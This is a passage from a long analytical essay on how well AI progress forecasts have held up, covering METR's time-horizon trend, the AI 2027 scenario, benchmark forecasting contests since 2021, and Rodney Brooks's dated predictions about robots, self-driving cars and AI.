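A few weeks after METR's paper appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems increasingly take over AI research. They noted that horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, as Kurzweil had assumed for computing power. On that assumption, by March 2027 AI systems could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person years.

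The authors have since compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress has been roughly 65 to 75 percent as fast as they predicted. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take 32 to 37 months, so the events it describes for March 2027 would happen between about December 2027 and May 2028. Kurzweil's example is a reason to be wary of forecasters who grade themselves, but these authors concluded that their own forecast was too fast.

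METR's plain exponential and the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* started from much the same data in the spring of 2025. Within a year the first had proved too slow and the second too fast, because they made different assumptions about the growth rate. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the grade for *AI 2027* also covers predictions other than time horizons.

### Which years to fit

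A forecaster who rejects acceleration still has to choose a starting point for the trend line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time for three starting points. The last column extrapolates each rate from Claude Opus 4.5 to a horizon of 167 hours.

| Systems released | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
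| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The same measurements are therefore consistent with dates almost 18 months apart. They are also consistent with current growth of either 17-fold a year, which would be startling, or 3.6-fold, which would be ordinary.

A forecaster could have chosen the recent trend in advance. Kwa and colleagues reported that systems from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that rate gives 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is off by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.8. But Kwa and colleagues, reasonably at the time, put little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on so few systems.

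Extrapolating training computation from recent years would have been a mistake, because OpenAI's 2012 to 2018 window covered an unusually fast period. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year across AI models since 2010, well under half of OpenAI's rate. Recent data therefore gave the better forecast for time horizons but a much worse one for computation, and neither outcome could have been predicted from the data in either series.

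Part of the steepening in METR's series comes from a change in its test tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed or removed some of the existing ones. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while that of the later GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Changes like these made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better, but says that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The table also predates the March correction, which lowered recent horizons more than early ones, so its shortest doubling time is probably a little too short.

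Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found another reason for caution. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's did.

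This affects the choice of fitting window. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of around six minutes in 2024, so a line that begins that year starts on the flat stretch, and some of its growth was probably easy to achieve. Growth in 2025 was harder, because the leading systems' horizons were already past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Objections to the measure

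Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, objected to the 50 percent standard. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. Kwa and colleagues had also calculated horizons at 80 percent success. These were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as at 50 percent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated that, if the trend holds, tasks that AI systems complete half the time should be completed 80 percent of the time by systems released about 14 months later.

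This answers Marcus's objection about the trend but not the one about usefulness, because many jobs need a success rate far above 80 percent. On the curve described earlier, a system with a 50 percent horizon of an hour has a 99 percent horizon of about 17 seconds. That figure is calculated from the formula, because METR has too few tasks to measure success rates near 100 percent.

Other critics questioned the sample of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, points out that the leading systems of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* adds that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet,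 released 15 months later, is clearly better.

Replying to similar complaints under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR has since more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but it has human times for only five of them. These objections are strong against ranking two recent systems or inferring a change of trend from one new point. They weaken the six-year trend much less. Horizons grew several thousandfold over that period, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat* accepts that the trend is visible.

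It is harder to establish whether the tasks resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the system is working. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On a few of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon based on a newcomer's time could therefore be a few minutes for an experienced employee. Kwa and colleagues concede that progress may be meaningfully slower on the tasks that would have to be automated to replace software engineers.

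In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam concluded that OpenAI's newer models had barely improved on a test made from the company's real research tasks. If he is right, the link between a longer horizon and useful research is weaker than METR's chart suggests, though one company's test covers a narrow kind of work. In an earlier note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors stood by the core results but wrote that many people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

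METR's forecast of a one-month horizon may be hard to score when its date arrives. The longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. Measuring a one-month horizon would require many tasks that each take several weeks, and professionals willing to spend that long on them. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR can extend the set much further, and see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with human time at the same rate on longer tasks.

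## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks since 2021

Forecasts made in contests are easier to judge than other forecasts because the organisers fix the question and the deadline in advance, participants state probabilities, and optimists and sceptics answer the same questions. Most contests about AI ask participants to predict scores on benchmarks, which are sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. The deadlines are usually one to three years away, so the results mainly show how well people forecast AI over short periods, and only during a few years of rapid progress.

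### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score by any AI system on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH, which his group had released, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tests whether systems can recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tests adversarial robustness, the ability to classify images correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool the system.

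Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark. They gave a central estimate and a probability distribution for each score.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. The record on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and the forecasters had not expected it to pass 50 percent until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was aggressive.

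The miss on MATH looks large partly because of timing. Google announced Minerva, the system that scored 50.3 percent, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be, but this doesn't explain the miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that with better software the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

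One of Steinhardt's readers suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the record rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. The reader picked this example after the result was known, but a forecaster in 2021 could have used it. It would have been more useful than extrapolation, because MATH was too new to have a trend.

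The second round of forecasts went better. By June 2023 the records were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, with a central estimate of 72.5 percent in July 2022. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing systems would already give about 74 percent.

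Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, based on past trends and a list of likely improvements. For MATH, he identified most of the changes that raised the score, but he forgot that developers usually train larger systems on more data. He also forgot that a new system might lack an advantage of the old one, and the next record-holder had much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. The first omission lowered his forecast and the second raised it, so its accuracy was partly luck.

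### Different errors for different measures

Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader contest from Metaculus, with 111 questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new research papers in some subfields of AI, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each one.

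For each question, Prieto worked out the percentile at which the true answer fell in the combined forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. He found no sign of bias overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in hardware and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though that could be chance.

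The participants therefore overestimated some of the inputs to AI and underestimated its abilities. This is roughly the opposite of what Kurzweil's critics expected, which was that hardware would advance quickly while software lagged. But Prieto warns that some of the measures have little to do with AI. Several hardware questions concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in a six-month period may depend on when conferences are held.

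The combined forecasts were not very good. About 30 percent of them did worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the permitted range. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, where it should have fallen four times as often.

### Superforecasters and experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science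 in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of the same type, and then joined mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for high-school students.

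| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the chance each group gave to all four outcomes occurring together, which is about 65 times higher for the experts. This assumes the four questions were independent, but better language models would raise all four results at once. If the questions amounted to a single test, the experts' advantage would be closer to a factor of three.

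The experts' lead on AI questions may also reflect optimism more than knowledge. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but the faster progress occurred only in AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

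### Scoring the olympiad forecast

The olympiad question is the easiest of the four to score because it has a yes-or-no outcome, whether a system had reached gold-medal standard by July 2025. One had, so the Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. In base 2, the superforecasters score −log₂(0.023) = 5.4 and the experts score −log₂(0.086) = 3.5.

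| Probability given to gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Both groups' Brier scores are close to the worst possible, and the difference between them looks small. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so it gives more weight to the experts having thought gold 3.7 times as likely as the other group did. It also penalizes mistaken certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who had given gold zero probability would have an infinite score, which later successes could not lower.

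If no system had reached gold standard in time, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been only 0.007 better than the experts'. Because one did, their score was 0.12 worse. That alone doesn't show that their 2.3 percent forecast was unreasonable, since events with that probability happen about one time in 43. The stronger evidence is that their forecasts were also too low on the three benchmark questions.

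### People against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

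This result doesn't show that extrapolation works for AI, because it pools questions about AI with others about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For example, a rule that predicts no nuclear attack will usually be right. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, since even people who expected some progress underestimated it.

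The trend rule's success on AI questions would depend heavily on when someone applied it. For example, just before Minerva, the record on MATH had hardly moved since the contest began, so a trend line would have predicted about 7 percent for June 2023. The table shows what simple rules would have predicted just after Minerva raised the record to 50.3 percent.

| Rule applied in July 2022 | Forecast for June 2023 | Compared with the actual 69.6% |
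|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19 points too low |
| Same gain in points as the year before | 93.7% | 24 points too high |
| Same percentage growth as the year before | 367% | Impossible |

Steinhardt and the Metaculus users both did better than any of these trend rules. They knew what kind of improvement had produced the jump and could judge how much more improvement was left. This is only one benchmark over one year, but it shows that people can sometimes beat a trend rule when the trend consists of a single jump.

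### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were unusually interested in AI and expected a lot of it. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results.

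The survey was still open in December 2024 when OpenAI announced o3, which raised several of the benchmark records. RE-Bench tests research engineering, and a score of 1 represents the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether systems can fix bugs in real software. Cybench uses cybersecurity competition tasks, OSWorld uses simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very difficult mathematics problems.

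| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on every benchmark, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On each benchmark, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the answer, which is close to 80 percent.

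The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among participants who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median happened to be 40 percent. The o3 figure of 24 percent also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which tend to give somewhat lower scores.

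Participants' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen of them gave and found that some hadn't extended the existing trend at all, but had noted that the tasks were hard and guessed a number. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest their systems were good at cyberattacks. The first group's error is fair evidence for using trends, but the second group's came from a mistaken theory about companies' incentives.

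Forecasts about money and public opinion were less accurate. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which many participants seem to have doubled or tripled. Even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold during the year. Only 58 percent of participants' 80 percent ranges contained the answer. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 percent did.

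The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its systems. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for autonomous action. The survey's organisers counted all three ratings as having risen, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 percent each time.

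### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 339 experts disagree widely. Differences between the experts account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

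Most of the survey's questions are still open, but existing results already set a minimum for two of the answers. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

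The experts' forecasts were too low, but the test is too small to show by how much. GPT-5.2 solved five of the section's 15 problems, which looks like four years of expected progress at once but is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Because the question counts the highest score anyone achieves, a lucky result still counts even if later scores are lower.

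In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

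The experts' forecast matched an extrapolation of the long-run trend but was lower than an extrapolation of the recent one. Extending 1.5 hours at METR's original rate for this measure, one doubling every 204 days, gives 3.6 hours at the end of 2026. Using a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for the 50 percent horizon since 2023, gives 5.8 hours.

### Are cautious forecasters critics of extrapolation?

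Low forecasts alone don't make the superforecasters in these contests critics of extrapolation, because a forecaster can predict a low score without disputing a trend. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7 percent on MATH, there was no established trend to dispute, and their figure was nearly double the existing record.

Extrapolating a trend can produce a more cautious forecast than experts give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster expects self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing to roughly double every year, from 2.2 percent in 2027 to 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027, more than three times as much, so the experts must expect something to speed up growth.

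The participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed more clearly with trend extrapolation when they forecast spending on training AI systems. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending to grow 6 to 11 percent a year and experts expected 6 to 20 percent, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 34 to 91 percent. Over eight years, growth of 11 percent a year multiplies spending by 2.3, while growth of 34 percent multiplies it by about ten. The participants were predicting a sharp break from the past. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, far faster than either group forecast and faster than even the top of Epoch AI's range.

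The same group can also extrapolate a trend over one period and reject extrapolation over another. The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 matched METR's long-run trend. That trend would reach a horizon of eight hours at 80 percent success in August 2027, but the median expert didn't expect this until 2030. The superforecasters expected it in 2028, so they were less cautious than the experts on this question.

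A better comparison would group people by their views before comparing their scores. The 2025 survey allows a rough version of this. Participants who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, ranked 41st out of 413 in the results the AI Futures Project published in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and worst on RE-Bench, where he overestimated progress.

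When someone expects human-level AI is a poor guide to the benchmark scores they expect. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that human-level AI is decades away, but he and Lifland disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal. A critic like him could predict every score correctly and still reject the conclusion that extrapolators draw from them.

### Scores that stop at 100 percent

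A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long. A system that scores 30 percent can double its score once but not twice. Forecasters can allow for this by extrapolating the odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. A score of 50 percent means odds of 1, 80 percent means odds of 4, and 99 percent means odds of 99. If the odds grow at a constant percentage rate, the score follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 percent. Elo ratings for games are also based on odds, in their case the odds of winning.

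The table converts some of the contest forecasts to odds. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath start from the records after o3.

| Benchmark and period | Predicted growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021–2022 | 2.0-fold | 13.7-fold |
| Cybench, 2025 | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
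| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |

Some of the errors look larger or smaller when measured in odds instead of percentage points. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high and the OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low, but in odds each was off by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. Gaining a few points is harder near the ceiling than in the middle, so measuring in points makes the SWE-bench Verified forecast look better than it was.

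The odds of a correct answer don't grow at a steady rate on benchmarks. On MATH they rose nearly 14-fold in the first year and only 2.3-fold in the second. Part of the reason is that a benchmark's problems may come in clumps of similar difficulty. Epoch AI's analyst had thought a score of 75 percent on FrontierMath was reasonable for the end of 2025, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half were at graduate level. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The levels didn't separate the problems that AI systems could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer without a full argument.

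Forecasters can be unsure of a benchmark's ceiling, though benchmarks should still be easier to forecast than ordinary S-curves, whose ceilings early data can't reveal. Some participants in the 2025 survey thought scores on SWE-bench Verified would climb quickly to about 90 percent and then stop. Scores stopped near 81 percent, which puzzled Epoch AI, and it doubted that faulty problems were the cause. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59 percent of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, which makes a ceiling in the 80s more plausible. A few other participants predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible average.

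Benchmarks also stop being useful quickly. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath had risen from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected set of problems. That gave forecasters little more than a year of data to extrapolate before scores approached 100 percent. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, so it suits exponential forecasts better, but in practice METR can measure it only as far as it has long enough tasks.

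## Sceptics' dated predictions and public bets

Critics of AI forecasts often say that something will take longer than people think, without saying how long. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he posted *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), which gave dates for 43 developments in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. He promised to grade them every year until 2050.

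Brooks gave dates for his predictions but no probabilities. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, others say "by" a certain year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Sometimes he combines the first two into a window, such as no earlier than 2023 and by 2027.

### Why Brooks expects technology to spread slowly

Brooks judges how long a technology will take partly by how much of it already exists. Electric cars are easy by this standard, because manufacturers have made brakes, seats and windscreen wipers for a century and can keep most of the car. The hyperloop, a proposal to send passengers through a tube in sealed capsules at hundreds of miles an hour, is hard. Engineers would have to invent almost everything, including a way to rescue people from a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station. He assumes a technology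 is a long way off if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, and only a little closer if there is a prototype.

Brooks also thinks people are slow to adopt technology that works. By 1996 engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In 2014, 99 percent of internet traffic still used the old one. Brooks admits his own rules of thumb would have led him to expect a complete switch by about 2010. His example for self-driving cars is a van that drove itself 20 kilometres along a German motorway in 1987. Thirty years later, companies were only beginning to put cars with nobody inside on public roads.

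Brooks (2026) roughly estimated these delays in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes another 20 years or more to come into wide use, and hardware takes longer. A technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. Hype spreads much faster, and he thinks people mistake its speed for the speed of everything else.

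Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies that such delays should keep shrinking. When a reader suggested that they might be, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about all of his examples. His warning is fair, but he had chosen examples that took a long time. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-year rule for software. Brooks could answer that chatting with a program is much easier than rebuilding a business around it.

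### How the predictions have done

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He thinks many of his readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven more dates before they were due and counted 19 still open.

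Some predictions have several dates, such as one for a laboratory demonstration and another for a product, so the 43 predictions contain 53 dates.

| Form | Dates | Still open | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than a given year | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| By, or in, a given year | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Not in my lifetime | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Nearly all of the 24 graded "no earlier than" dates held. Brooks (2023) marked one prediction as too pessimistic in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, and another, about driverless taxis, is open to dispute.

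He did less well when he predicted that something would happen. By his own grading, he got six of the nine dates right. Three of those six were predictions of when academics, the technical press and the popular press would start discussing the limits or the end of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. His date for academics was 2017, which had ended the day before he published, and he noted that they were already doing it. His three misses were a second company launching people into orbit from the United States by 2022, tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and a widely used conversational program that remembers long-term context by 2025.

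Brooks may have been too hard on himself about the conversational program. He argues that systems like ChatGPT still lack a proper memory of past events. But by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, so another grader might have counted his prediction as a success. He was more generous to himself about spaceflight. He introduced his two early verdicts by saying that events had guaranteed he was correct, but then acknowledged that he had been too optimistic about one of them.

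Six of the "no earlier than" predictions he graded early were for 2027 or 2028. He also graded his hyperloop prediction, "not in my lifetime", 26 years early because no company was still working on a hyperloop. These grades seem unlikely to change, but they add to his total of correct predictions before the periods they cover have ended.

### Why "no earlier than" is easier to satisfy than a date

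A forecast that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Suppose an invention that has not yet arrived has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it takes more than ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The chance that it arrives in years 11 to 15 is 14 percent, and the chance that it arrives in year 11 is 3 percent. Three forecasters with the same beliefs about the invention could therefore have very different success rates, depending on which of these claims they made.

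A forecast in 2018 that nothing on the list would ever happen would have matched almost all of Brooks's successes with this form. It would have been wrong in the six cases where he correctly predicted that something would happen by a given date.

Brooks does not treat these successes as proof of accuracy. His prediction that no motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021 was correct, but in 2022 he regraded it as too optimistic because nobody seemed to be working on such lanes. In his overall verdict, he treats his "no earlier than" dates as rough guesses about when things would happen, which is a stricter test than what he wrote. A "no earlier than" prediction is most informative when other people are confidently predicting an earlier date.

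### Electric cars and household robots

Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and many people on social media told him he was far too pessimistic.

For a while it looked as if they might be right. In the third quarter of 2022, electric cars made up 6 percent of sales, and the number sold was 68 percent higher than a year earlier. Brooks cautioned that one good quarter was not enough to establish a trend, but he calculated that the same growth would take electric cars' share to 28 percent in 2025. Even growth of 50 percent a year would bring it to 30 percent in 2026, a year before his date.

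The share in 2025 was less than 8.5 percent. Extrapolating the growth of 2022 gave a figure more than three times too high, while a no-change forecast of 6 percent would have been too low by a factor of at most about 1.4. Growth had stalled long before the federal tax credit for buyers ended in September 2025. The share stayed between 7.2 and 8.9 percent in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2025. A forecast based only on the technology could not have predicted both this result and the one in Norway, where the share reached 89 percent in 2024, which Brooks attributes largely to taxes on petrol cars.

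Brooks was also right about robots for the home. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American house, including its clutter and steps. By his account, the best home robots still cannot manage a single step. He excludes small four-legged robots, partly because he thinks they are unsafe around children, though he had not mentioned that condition in 2018.

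Brooks's prediction about care robots depends less on such judgements. He said that no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. He graded this prediction 18 months early because nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly. At the same time, he settled a similar prediction about robots that carry parcels from a van into a house. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting the makers of humanoid robots, but he also has decades of experience with the problems those makers face.

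### The next big thing in AI

In 2018 Brooks predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. He said somebody was already working on it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, became the next big thing in 2023. The paper that introduced their key design appeared in June 2017.

Brooks counts this as correct, but says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be LLMs. Even at the start of 2023, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. His prediction did not describe what the new systems would be able to do, so it would have been little help to anyone deciding how to prepare for them.

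Whether LLMs go beyond deep learning is also debatable, since they are neural networks with even more layers. But they do fit what Brooks said he meant. When a reader objected in 2018 that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, he explained that the hype would move on to a new "poster child" for AI.

They fit badly with Brooks's prediction in the same post that AI would consist of "point solutions", each good at one thing, for "a long, long time to come". Five years later, a single LLM could translate, write programs and answer questions on most academic subjects. Brooks set no date for this prediction, so he does not grade it, but it looks like his largest mistake about AI.

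### Driverless taxis with remote helpers

Brooks predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have driverless taxis that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within even a limited area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Brooks (2025) introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of simply marking the prediction as wrong. It covers achievements that resemble what he had said would take much longer but are not what companies had promised.

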